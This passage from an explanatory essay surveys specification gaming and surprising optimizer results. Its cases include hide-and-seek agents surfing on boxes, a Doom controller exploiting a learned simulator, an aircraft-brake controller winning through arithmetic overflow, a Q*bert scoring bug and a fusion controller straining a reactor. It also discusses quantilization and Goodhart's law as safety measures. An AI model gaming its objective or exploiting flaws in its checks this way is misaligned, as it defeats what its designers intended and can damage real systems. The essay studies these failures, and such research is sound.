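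In early versions, the floor had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders learned to pick up a piece of wall and run backwards with it, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The hiders always won. This strategy didn't need any fault in the physics, though it is often described together with the agents' exploits of the physics engine. Children could do the same with a sheet of plywood in a big enough field, so it is closer to the circling boat than to the twitching swimmers. The researchers added walls around the play area and a penalty of 10 for agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square.

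The agents then developed strategies closer to what the researchers had hoped for. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and "surf" it across the floor to the hiders' shelter.

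The agents were spheres with no legs, and they moved by applying a force directly to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. If an agent stood on a box and held on to it while pushing itself forwards, the box moved too, and the agent could surf across the floor. A real person standing on a crate can't do this, because walking works by pushing backwards against the floor, and the person's feet are on the crate. The simulator left out this reaction force whenever an agent moved. Surfing and running were the same action, but the missing force made no visible difference when agents ran on the floor, because a real runner could have moved in the same way.

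The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter, though small teams often ran out of time. Hiders also learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, so that it went through the wall. This was physically impossible in the world the designers had in mind, but it served about the same purpose as locking the ramps to keep them from the seekers, which was allowed.

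Baker and colleagues were ambivalent about surfing. They count it as the fifth of six stages in the agents' growing sophistication, but their discussion lists it among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent. The agents could also surprise them without exploiting the simulator's faults. In a variant of the game, the hiders had to keep the seekers away from 50 pieces of food, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around as much of it as possible. Instead, the hiders used the head start to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers call this "completely surprising", but a bystander would not have found it strange.

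### A learned copy of Doom

A simulator can be learned from data instead of programmed rule by rule. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to imitate a scene from the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. From 10,000 games of random play, one network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned copy of the game.

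In the first experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all during some games. When a fireball began to form, the player moved in a way that extinguished it.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for this. First, the controller received the second network's internal state, in effect the memory of the game, as an input, while a human player sees only the screen. Second, the networks had learned only from random play, so an unusual sequence of moves could lead to situations they predicted poorly, including ones where fireballs disappeared. Nobody had written a rule about fireballs, so there was no faulty rule to point to, as there was in Sims's simulator.

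The same paper contains another result that is easy to confuse with this one, but in which the controller didn't have to do anything clever. The prediction network gives a set of possible next states with probabilities, and a setting called the temperature determines how freely the program samples from the less likely ones. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fired, whatever the player did. At any given moment a monster is presumably most likely to do nothing, so a program that nearly always picks the likeliest outcome never produces a fireball.

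| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned copy | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

These figures are averages. A player who moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the controller with the nearly perfect score in the copy did no better than random in the real game, where the monsters shoot. At that temperature nearly any controller would have scored just as well in the copy, so it would be wrong to say that this one had learned to stop the monsters from firing.

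Raising the temperature made the copy less predictable and its loopholes less reliable. Fireballs wandered more than they did in the real game and sometimes killed the player for no apparent reason. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the copy. Its real-game score also beat the 820 steps of the best previously listed entry, though its results varied a lot. At 1.30, the copy became so difficult that the controller learned less.

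### A chip that depended on its own temperature

All these exploits depended on a flaw in the simulator. A search that tests its candidates on real hardware has no simulated physics to break, but two well-known experiments of this kind also produced results that baffled the experimenters.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections depend on bits that the user loads. The genome was the 1,800 bits that configured a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's cells. To score a candidate, the equipment loaded its bits into the chip and measured what the chip did.

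The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. McDaniel describes the test in lecture slides that share the title of Thompson's paper. Each candidate heard ten half-second tones, five of each pitch, in random order with no gaps. It scored well if its output voltage differed clearly between the two pitches. Each new genome had 2.7 mutations on average.

Engineers normally treat such a chip as a collection of switches that are either on or off. They use a clock signal to keep the switches in step, so they can ignore what the voltages do in between. Thompson's circuit had no clock, so what the voltages do in between is part of how it behaves. Its cells react within billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second per cycle, so the circuit had to respond to periods tens of thousands of times longer than the reaction time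 of its parts.

Lehman and colleagues write that after 5,000 generations the circuit could distinguish the tones perfectly, as Thompson had hoped, but he was surprised when he examined how it worked. The circuit worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Some cells had no connection to the part of the circuit that produced the output, so Thompson expected that disabling them would have no effect, but it made the circuit perform worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling", but don't explain exactly how the cells influenced one another.

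These influences are ordinary. Every chip's behaviour changes slightly with temperature, no two chips are quite identical, and neighbouring wires disturb each other. Chip makers work hard to keep these effects from mattering to the user. The evolutionary algorithm tested every candidate on one chip in one laboratory, so a circuit lost no points if it would have failed on the next chip. The circuit it produced was a real tone detector, though it would have made a poor product. Thompson's method was meant to let evolution go beyond conventional design, and the paper describes the result as highly efficient, with "a richer structure and dynamics".

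### An oscillator that was a radio

Dharna and colleagues recount the other experiment, which Bird and Layzell published in 2002. The two researchers wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, on a board of programmable switches and transistors. An oscillator usually relies on a capacitor, a part that stores charge, and the time the capacitor takes to charge and discharge sets the wave's rhythm. Bird and Layzell left capacitors out to see whether evolution would find another way to set the rhythm.

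The fitness function rewarded a circuit for producing any signal, for coming close to 25,000 cycles per second, and for holding that frequency steadily. The first reward gave evolution a starting point, since a random circuit is much more likely to produce noise than a clean wave. One evolved circuit got an almost perfect score, but when the researchers looked at its output on an oscilloscope, the frequency was jumping about. The circuit was a radio receiver, not an oscillator. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an antenna, and the transistors amplified radio waves from nearby computers.

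The test sampled each signal for two milliseconds, which is only 50 cycles at the target frequency, so a signal could drift considerably over a full second and still look steady in the sample. Together with the reward for noise, this makes the radio partly an ordinary case of specification gaming. A longer sample might well have ruled it out, just as a longer test would have put Sims's falling creatures at a disadvantage. But nobody could have learned from the score that radio waves were available as a resource. Bird and Layzell concluded that this kind of evolution may exploit any physical characteristic that can influence a circuit, anywhere in the circuit's surroundings.

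Circuits also very commonly pick up stray radio signals. Engineers put sensitive equipment in metal cases to prevent this, and people used to hear the interference whenever a mobile phone lay too close to a loudspeaker. The evolved circuit drew a normal amount of power and did not affect the computers whose signals it received. Its solution was extreme only to someone who assumed that an oscillator makes its own wave.

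### Impossible in one world and ordinary in another

In both the simulations and the hardware experiments, somebody's simplified picture of the world differed from what the search was dealing with. A simulation runs the simplified picture itself, so if the picture contains energy that the real world doesn't have, anything that moves in the simulation can use it. In Thompson's laboratory, engineers used the simplified picture to think about chips, but the search worked with the silicon, including physical effects that the picture left out. If Thompson had evolved the circuit in a simulator that represented only ideal switches, the search could not have used heat or coupling, because neither would have existed there.

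Whether a simulator exploit is physically ordinary depends on whether we mean the physics of the modelled world or of the computer running the simulation. A creature that speeds through water by twitching is impossible in the world Sims was modelling, but it was routine for the computer, which calculated the twitches with the same additions and multiplications as normal swimming strokes.

Unlike the paused game and the circling boat, the drifting robots and the surfing seekers would look bizarre even to a bystander who didn't know the task, because they clash with what everybody expects of solid objects. Some simulated quantities, such as the speed of the twitching swimmers, also went well beyond what is physically possible.

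But these cases are weak evidence that a real-world optimizer would reach such quantities, since the energy came from simulation errors that have no counterpart in the real world. The hardware experiments are closer to that situation, and there the unexpected influences were too weak for engineers to have included them in their model of the device. Two experiments with small circuits aren't enough to show that such influences will always be weak. A search with access to stronger effects than stray radio waves might well use those too.

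A simulator exploit can also have consequences outside the simulator if someone connects the finished controller to a real machine. The machine carries out the same commands, but real physics determines their effects. In the Doom case, the player just died within a few seconds. The consequences would be more serious for an aircraft brake whose controller had earned perfect scores by making a force too large for the program to store. The fusion controller did strain a real reactor.

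## Which surprising solutions were extreme in a measurable quantity?

In a few of the documented cases, a quantity went far outside its usual range, and an observer could have confirmed this without knowing what the designer wanted. These cases count against the idea that surprising solutions are extreme only relative to expectations. They differ considerably in which quantity was extreme and whether it reached those values in the real world.

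### A lens more than 20 metres thick

In 1990 the International Lens Design Conference asked participants to design a system of four simple lenses that would focus light of a single colour as sharply as possible. The score was the size of the blurred spot that a distant point of light leaves in the image, averaged over three angles. *Lens System Design and Re-Engineering with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Beaulieu, Gagné and Parizeau, 2002) quotes the rules, which required glass at least 2 mm thick but set "no upper limit on the size of the lens". The 11 best entries fell into two families of similar designs, and the organizers concluded that these appeared to be the best possible.

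An evolutionary algorithm later did better. Lehman and colleagues write that its design beat both families by a factor of two, and that one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. The team's own paper, *Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007), reports a smaller improvement, with a blur of 0.00167 mm, 23 percent less than the best human entry's 0.00218 mm. The system was 23 metres long, although the rules asked for a focal length of only 100 mm. The factor of two may belong to a different lens by the same team, a small one for a digital camera sensor. *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design* (Thibault, Gagné and colleagues, 2005) describes that lens as better than the experts' version by almost a factor of two.

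The lens probably did not need to be so long to produce a sharp image, but the score did not reward shorter designs. In their 2002 experiments, Beaulieu and colleagues had limited each piece of glass and each gap to 250 mm. Their best design was about 60 cm long and had a blur of 0.0016 mm. The additional 22 metres seem to have improved the image little, if at all, though the comparison is rough because the two publications give slightly different figures even for the best human entry.

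The sources report no software bug here, and a lens like this would bend light roughly as the program calculated, if anyone could make one. The solution was clearly extreme in length, a quantity that any lens maker would have cared about beforehand.

### Atoms at a single point

William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, like the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for the arrangements with the lowest energy. According to Lehman and colleagues, it placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which reduced the distance between them to zero, the lowest possible value.

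Lehman and colleagues don't give the physicists' formula, but a standard one for the energy of two atoms, the Buckingham potential, shows how this can happen:

E(r) = Ae^(−Br) − C/r⁶

Here r is the distance between the atoms, and A, B and C are positive constants that researchers fit to the material. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. The formula works well at ordinary distances. But as r approaches zero, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. Real atoms repel each other very strongly when they are that close. Someone who uses the formula only for atoms at their normal spacing may never notice the problem, but a search for the lowest energy favours placing atoms this close together. If sixty atoms are all at one point, all 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs have this impossible energy.

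The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The physicists then changed the model so that atoms could no longer coincide. The next search again found very low energies and violated a physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues don't say which law it was, so we can't tell whether a variable went to its limit the second time.

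### A force too large to store

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the system slows the aircraft by applying pressure to two drums attached to the cable. A good controller had to stop the aircraft without overstressing the hook, cable, airframe or pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

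They worked by creating an enormous force. A computer sets aside a fixed amount of space for each number, and in some formats a number that is too large starts again from zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. For example, a 16-bit counter holds whole numbers up to 65,535, so it records

recorded force = true force − 65,536 × (number of times the counter has rolled over)

A force of 65,540 units would be recorded as 4. Feldt's simulator may have stored its numbers differently, but it also sometimes treated a huge force as zero. A force of zero causes no stress, so the controller got a perfect score.

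The force was extreme by anyone's standards, although the objective did not favour large forces. A controller that braked this hard should have received one of the worst possible scores, but an arithmetic overflow gave it one of the best. The search therefore reached this extreme because of the error, rather than by maximising a rewarded quantity as one might expect from the smiling faces.

### A distant move and a million points

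Students in a 1997 graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that calculated the coordinates of its moves with an exponential function, so a modest internal value could produce a very large coordinate (14, for instance, would become e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million). The network won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

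Suppose an opponent used one byte for each square. A board of a million squares by a million would need a trillion bytes, while a PC of the time might have had 64 million, enough for a board of 8,000 by 8,000. A move 10,000 squares away in both directions would therefore have caused a crash, and a move a hundred times farther away would have won no more games. The move had to be far enough away to cause a crash, but the objective did not reward any extra distance.

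In the Atari game Q\*bert, the extreme quantity was the score. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train a network to play the game. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, played a game with each, and combined the best 50 into the next network. After one training run, the network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms started to blink, and the network collected close to a million points before the time limit without advancing to the next level.

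According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best score was around 24,000, and the game's own counter rolls over after 99,999, so a player looking at the screen might have seen an unremarkable number. The bug was also hard to trigger. The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games, although the games differed only in how long the player stood still at the start. Its average was 263,242, about what we would expect from eight games near a million and 22 with few points. The networks from the other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

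A bystander would have seen a small orange character hopping on flashing tiles. A score of a million is extreme only in the way that the result of any successful search is meant to be, and its size depended on when the researchers stopped the game.

### Why a maximum often lies at an edge

Mathematics gives a reason to expect some solutions of this kind. Suppose that a factory's program chooses two quantities, its output x, which can be anything from 0 to 10, and its water use z, which can be anything from 0 to 1,000. The program maximizes

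x + 0.01z

On a graph, the possible choices fill a rectangle. From any point inside it, the program can raise the score by increasing x or z, so none of these points is the best. On the right-hand edge, x is already 10, but the program can still increase z. The score reaches its maximum of 20 only at the top right corner, where x = 10 and z = 1,000.

This holds for any linear objective, one that multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds the results. Along a straight line, such an objective rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same, so its highest value on any segment is at one of the ends. We can therefore move from any inside point to some point on the boundary without lowering the score. If the region is bounded and has flat sides, we can repeat this along the sides until we reach a corner. No point in such a region scores higher than the best corner, though others may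 tie with it.

The size of the weight on z doesn't change where the maximum is. If we reduce it from 0.01 to 0.000001, all the water together adds only 0.001 to the score, but the maximum is still at z = 1,000. A perfect search would find it, though a real one might overlook so small a gain. If the weight is negative, the best choice is z = 0, which is also a limit.

If the weight is exactly zero, the objective is just x, and every choice with x = 10 gets the same score, whether it uses no water, 370 litres or 1,000. The value of z therefore depends on where the search started and how it moved. It might be extreme, but we have no particular reason to expect that.

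This matters for Stuart Russell's warning, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), that an optimizer will "often" set the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values. If we care about one of those variables, Russell adds, the solution "may be highly undesirable". He compares this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, who got exactly what they asked for.

In the factory example with a weight of zero, the objective leaves out z, but z does not have to go to an extreme. So Russell's "often" must depend on some connection between the variables. One possibility is a shared constraint. Suppose that output and water compete for the same budget:

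100x + z ≤ 1,000

If the program sets x to 10, it uses the whole budget, so z has to be 0 even though the objective never mentions it. With a budget of 1,500, z could be anything up to 500. So a variable that the objective ignores goes to an extreme when it competes with the objective for something scarce, as other uses of matter compete with the tiny smiling faces. A variable can also affect the score indirectly. Mickey's objective doesn't mention the amount of water, but more water makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, so water gets a tiny positive weight.

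*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* responds to Russell's sentence by saying that it is "not immediately obvious that this is true". It argues that extreme values are likely if the system maximizes or minimizes some of the variables in its objective until they reach values we wouldn't normally encounter, but might not be if those variables only need to have plausible values.

An objective that isn't linear can also have its maximum inside the region. Suppose that water becomes increasingly expensive as the factory uses more of it:

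x + 0.01z − 0.00001z²

The best choice is now x = 10 and z = 500, with a score of 12.5. Using no water or all of it scores only 10. Many engineering problems are like this, because too much of something is as bad as too little. So even a perfect optimizer may leave a variable in the middle of its range if the objective includes the harm from both extremes.

### Ordinary solutions at the edge and strange ones inside

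A solution can lie at a boundary without being strange, because the intended solution may lie at one too. In the factory example, the maximum output of 10 is probably what the owner wanted. In a real example, the lens competition, two of the four lenses in the best human entry were exactly 2 mm thick, the minimum that the rules allowed, according to a table in Beaulieu and colleagues. Apparently nobody thought it odd that the experts had chosen the thinnest lenses they could.

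The best evolved design from 2002 had all its thicknesses and gaps inside the ranges the team had set, but its arrangement differed significantly from both families of human designs. Beaulieu and colleagues thought the algorithm had probably discovered a new class of solution. By the experts' standards, the evolved design was more unusual than the human entry, although it was farther from the limits.

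Limiting one variable also doesn't control the others. The team's small lens had to fit into 44 mm, which ruled out anything like the 23-metre design, but the score didn't include how precisely a workshop would have to make it. In the analysis by Thibault and colleagues, an error of a tenth of a millimetre in the thickness of one lens in the evolved design could increase the size of the blurred spot by 1,500 percent. The worst single error in the experts' design increased it by 109 percent. Overall, the evolved lens was up to four times as sensitive to such errors, and it lost its advantage once the team allowed for them. It would have looked like an ordinary small lens to a bystander, and its extreme sensitivity would have shown only in the calculations or in the finished product.

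### In reality, in a model or on a scoreboard

In most of these cases, the extreme value existed only inside a computer.

| Case | Quantity | How far it went | Where it was extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens system | Length | 23 metres | In a model |
| Carbon atoms | Distance between atoms | Zero | In a model |
| Aircraft brake | Braking force | Too large to store | In a model |
| Tic-tac-toe | Distance of the move, and memory use | Enough to crash the opponents | Distance in the game, memory in reality |
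| Q\*bert | Score | Nearly a million points | On a scoreboard |
| Fusion controller | Mechanical strain | Enough to worry the physicists | In reality |

Sims's tall creatures and the hide-and-seek agents that ran away forever would belong in the same group as the lens, because the creatures' height and the agents' distance grew only in a simulation.

The tic-tac-toe player did use up a limited resource, its opponents' computer memory. But the only damage was some crashed programs and lost games, and running out of memory is a common computer problem.

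The fusion controller, which strained an expensive machine, fits Russell's warning better than any other case here. Its reward depended on the plasma and left out the strain on the reactor, which the physicists cared about. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Riedmiller says the physicists were afraid that the reactor's mechanical system would break at some point if the team kept using those coils. He gives no measurement of the strain, so we don't know how close it came to the machine's limit. The strain was worse than a careful engineer would have accepted, but it is weaker evidence of an extreme quantity than a lens 23 metres long.

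Most of the searches in these collections ran entirely in software, where researchers can easily test millions of candidates, so most of the extremes were bound to turn up there. This doesn't show that real-world searches stay within reasonable limits. The results outside the computer would also vary from case to case. Nobody can put 60 carbon atoms at one point. A real aircraft brake could not produce an unlimited force, but a controller that signaled for one might get as much as the machinery could deliver, with a pilot in the aircraft. A workshop with enough glass and money could at least attempt the lens.

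## Can distance from the designer's expectations be measured?

A 23-metre lens is easy to compare with a shorter one, but expectations have no obvious unit. Information theory supplies one. If P(x) is the probability of an outcome x, then its surprisal is

s(x) = −log₂ P(x)

and the unit is the bit. One toss of a fair coin that lands heads carries 1 bit. Ten heads in a row have a probability of 1/1,024 and carry 10 bits. A certain outcome carries none, and each halving of the probability adds one more bit.

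The formula needs a reference distribution, which gives each possible solution a probability. This distribution could describe what the designer expected, what human experts would do, what a random sample of candidates would contain, or what the search would return over many runs. The same solution can have a high surprisal under one distribution and a low one under another, as happened with some small robots.

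### Robots that spun towards the light

*Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes eight robots moving around a 130 by 200 cm pen with a lamp in the middle. Each robot was 12 cm across and had two motors and two light sensors. A robot that reached the lamp gained "energy", a number in its memory, and then drove to a random place at the edge to start again. The robots broadcast slightly mutated copies of their genes to any neighbour within a few centimetres. Robots with more energy broadcast more often and were less likely to accept genes from others, so good controllers spread without a central computer to pick the parents.

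Robots of this kind are well known from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*. In his design, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so more light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster and steers the robot left, towards the light. According to Lehman and colleagues, the initial question was whether evolution would find this solution. The team also tuned a controller of this type by hand as a benchmark, so in this case the designers had written down an example of what they had in mind.

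In many runs, evolution instead produced robots that turned in one direction all the time and approached the lamp in loops by tightening or loosening the curve. Some backed into the light. The evolved robots reached the lamp somewhat more often than the hand-tuned ones, even though looping looks inefficient. Watson and colleagues put the probability that evolution really did better at 0.935, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The looping robots could go faster than the hand-tuned ones. Watson and colleagues had to run the hand-tuned controller below full speed because the robots read their light sensors so rarely that a fast one could drive past the lamp before correcting its course.

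Suppose that the designer had given spinning a probability of 1 percent, and that 60 percent of randomly chosen controllers spin. Both numbers are invented. The surprisals are then

designer: −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits

random sampling: −log₂ 0.60 ≈ 0.7 bits

Spinning is nearly as surprising to the designer as seven heads in a row, but among the possible controllers it is less surprising than heads on a single toss. The difference of 5.9 bits means that spinning is about 60 times as likely as the designer expected, and it measures how badly the designer misjudged what most controllers do.

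Lehman and colleagues report that the robots' designers did find something like this: spinning fills an extremely large part of the genetic space, and Braitenberg's solution a relatively tiny part. The 2002 paper is more cautious and mentions the larger share only as one possible reason why looping was so common. But the controllers are simple enough for a rough check. Each has four weights, which are whole numbers from −8 to 7, so there are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible controllers. Two weights set the speeds of the wheels, and the other two change these speeds when the left sensor is the brighter one. The robot turns left if its right wheel is faster, and right if its left wheel is faster. If we assume that the motors can produce every speed the weights call for, we can count how many controllers turn in which way:

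| How the robot turns | Controllers | Share | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same way, whichever side is brighter | 45,800 | 69.9% | 0.5 bits |
| Towards the brighter side | 6,580 | 10.0% | 3.3 bits |
| Away from the brighter side | 6,580 | 10.0% | 3.3 bits |
| Not at all, in at least one of the two situations | 6,576 | 10.0% | 3.3 bits |

These figures cover only the direction of turning. A Braitenberg robot also has to drive forwards and turn gently, so only some of the 10 percent that turn in the right directions are Braitenberg robots, and many of the robots that always turn the same way presumably never reach the lamp. Still, a random controller is about seven times as likely to turn in the way that surprised the designers as in the way they expected.

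This fits poorly with the idea that surprising solutions come from the edges of the solution space, because spinning was typical of the space and the behaviour people had in mind was rare. If "extreme" means rare, the word applies to Braitenberg's solution rather than to spinning.

Evolution also differs from random sampling. Watson and colleagues started all the weights at zero, mutations changed them by at most one at a time, and robots that reached the lamp spread more of their genes. A solution can be very rare in a random sample and still be what such a search nearly always finds. Almost any good walking gait is an example, because most random controllers for a legged robot make it twitch or fall. We could estimate the search's own distribution of solutions by running it many times and counting the results.

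### Move 37

The best-known figure for how surprising a solution was comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a diagonal approach to an opposing stone. Players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that shocked Go players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones might have made a mistake.

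In a post published after the match, Google estimated from its data that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing this move. That is −log₂ 0.0001, or about 13.3 bits. Fan Hui, a professional player who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, explains on Google Arts & Culture that the number came from AlphaGo's own calculations. The source was presumably AlphaGo's network for predicting human moves, which was trained on 30 million positions from online games. The figure is therefore a model's estimate, not a count of human moves in that position. Estimates for such rare moves are hard to check because the training games contain few examples of them.

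A player choosing moves at random would have been more likely to play Move 37 than a trained human. The board has 361 points, and 36 moves had already been played, so about 325 points were empty. A random choice among them has a surprisal of about 8.3 bits, 5 bits less than the human figure. Trained players were about 30 times less likely than a random player to choose the move because they had learned to avoid it.

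The AlphaGo that played in Seoul was presumably much more likely than any person to play move 37, because it had learned how good the move was and chose moves for their expected results. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that a second copy trained on the same human games might never have learned this, because its practice games against itself could have gone differently.

Humans also make moves with high surprisal, so a high value doesn't show that a machine chose the move. Google gives the same probability, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

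The human distribution has also shifted since the match. Silver says that people now think a move like Move 37 is reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. If one player in 100 would consider it today (an invented number), its surprisal has fallen from 13.3 bits to 6.6, although the move is physically the same ordinary placement of a stone that it was in 2016.

"Human players" can also cover groups with very different habits. Libratus, a program that beat top poker professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars when there were only 100 in the pot. Noam Brown, who led the project, told an interviewer that people usually bet between 25 and 100 dollars into such a pot, or 150 if they feel adventurous. Top players had long ignored huge bets because they associated them with bad players, who often bet everything for no reason. Such a bet was therefore much more surprising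 from an expert than from a beginner, though its size was extreme by either standard.

### Choosing from the better part of what is ordinary

A reference distribution can also be part of a search, as a way to keep it from straying too far. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A program that maximizes expected score picks the best action it can find. A quantilizer works differently:

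1. It starts from a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. It ranks the actions by expected score.
3. It keeps the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability in γ.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ.

With q = 0.1, the program acts like a person on their best day in ten, as judged by the score. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action the person might conceivably take.

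Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can cause. Let c(x) be the cost of action x in ways that the score leaves out. Nobody has to know what c is, but it can't be negative. Let Q(x) be the probability that the quantilizer picks x. Actions in the top fraction have their base probability divided by q, and the others have a probability of zero, so Q(x) is never more than γ(x)/q. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets something in between.) Therefore

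Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ Σ (γ(x)/q)c(x) = (1/q) Σ γ(x)c(x)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of drawing an action from the base distribution γ. A program that picks from the top 10 percent therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of γ, and one that picks from the top 1 percent has an expected cost at most 100 times that of γ.

Taking logarithms of Q(x) ≤ γ(x)/q shows that a quantilizer can reduce an action's surprisal by at most log₂(1/q) bits from its value under γ. For q = 0.01, that limit is 6.6 bits. If γ had described human Go players, a quantilizer with this q would have played Move 37 at most 1 percent of the time, however good the move was.

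The effect depends on γ. Suppose we quantilize the light-seeking robots with q = 0.1 and use the invented numbers again. If γ is the designer's expectations, the probability of spinning starts at 1 percent and can rise to at most 10 percent. If γ is a random draw from the possible controllers, it starts at 60 percent, so the limit is 600 percent and has no effect.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simpler approximation, in which a program draws several actions from the base distribution and returns the best. The same kind of bound applies, because the program can only return an action it has drawn. With N draws, the probability of returning action x is at most N × γ(x), and the expected cost is at most N times that of the base distribution. The paper also points out that a program that draws a single action from a good person's repertoire is very unlikely to take over the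 world, but equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. The bound doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, since both are improbable under the base distribution.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also when the ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem partly because the bound multiplies with each choice. If a program with q = 0.1 makes ten choices in a row, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under γ. A sequence that no person would follow in practice might then become quite likely, although each step looks fairly normal.

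### When a measure leaves familiar territory

At least one form of Goodhart's law also depends on what counts as ordinary. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen to a proxy, a measure that stands in for the real goal. In "extremal Goodhart", someone observes that the proxy and the goal go together in ordinary circumstances, then selects so strongly for the proxy that circumstances are no longer ordinary. The reference distribution here is the set of situations in which people observed the relationship.

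As an invented example, suppose that we want a light-seeking robot to reach its lamp as often as possible and use the speed v of its motors as a proxy. Let the true rate of visits be

visits per minute = v − v²/20

and suppose that we have tried only speeds from 0 to 2. In that range the second term is never more than 0.2, so the simpler rule "visits = v" fits well. A search that trusts this rule and can raise the speed to 20 will do so, expecting 20 visits a minute. It gets none, because the second term has grown to 20 as well. The best speed would have been 10, with 5 visits a minute. The real hand-tuned robots had a problem of this kind, since above a certain speed they began to miss the lamp.

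Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, meaning that the rule leaves out terms that were too small to notice in the observed range. The formula that let carbon atoms collapse to a single point failed in much the same way. They also describe a change of regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some threshold. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so readings near its maximum no longer predict damage the way lower readings do.

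How much damage strong selection does may depend on the rarest cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the result of optimizing a measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how likely very large gaps are. Optimizing the measure can make the goal worse if the tail is long, but the damage is less severe if the tail is short enough. The danger is therefore hard to estimate from data, because observations are scarcest in the tail.

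The name "extremal" refers to an extreme value of the proxy, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the failure as optimization that leaves "the realm of the typical". A program can leave typical situations without driving its proxy to an extreme, as Murphy's did when it paused Tetris. The counters that served as its proxy were only slightly higher than a few seconds earlier, but a paused game with a full board was presumably nothing like the play in Murphy's recording, where rising counters had accompanied progress.

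### A test that requires a surprised observer

Researchers in artificial life, who build simple programs and machines that behave somewhat like living things, have tried to define surprise without using probabilities. They often describe a system's behaviour as "emergent" when many simple interactions add up to something that nobody had explicitly programmed, but they have never agreed on what the word means. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed in 1999 that the field adopt a test, which would work like a certification mark. It has three conditions:

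- *Design.* The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in some language, L1.
- *Observation.* An observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in another language, L2.
- *Surprise.* The observer finds the link between the two descriptions non-obvious, and is therefore surprised.

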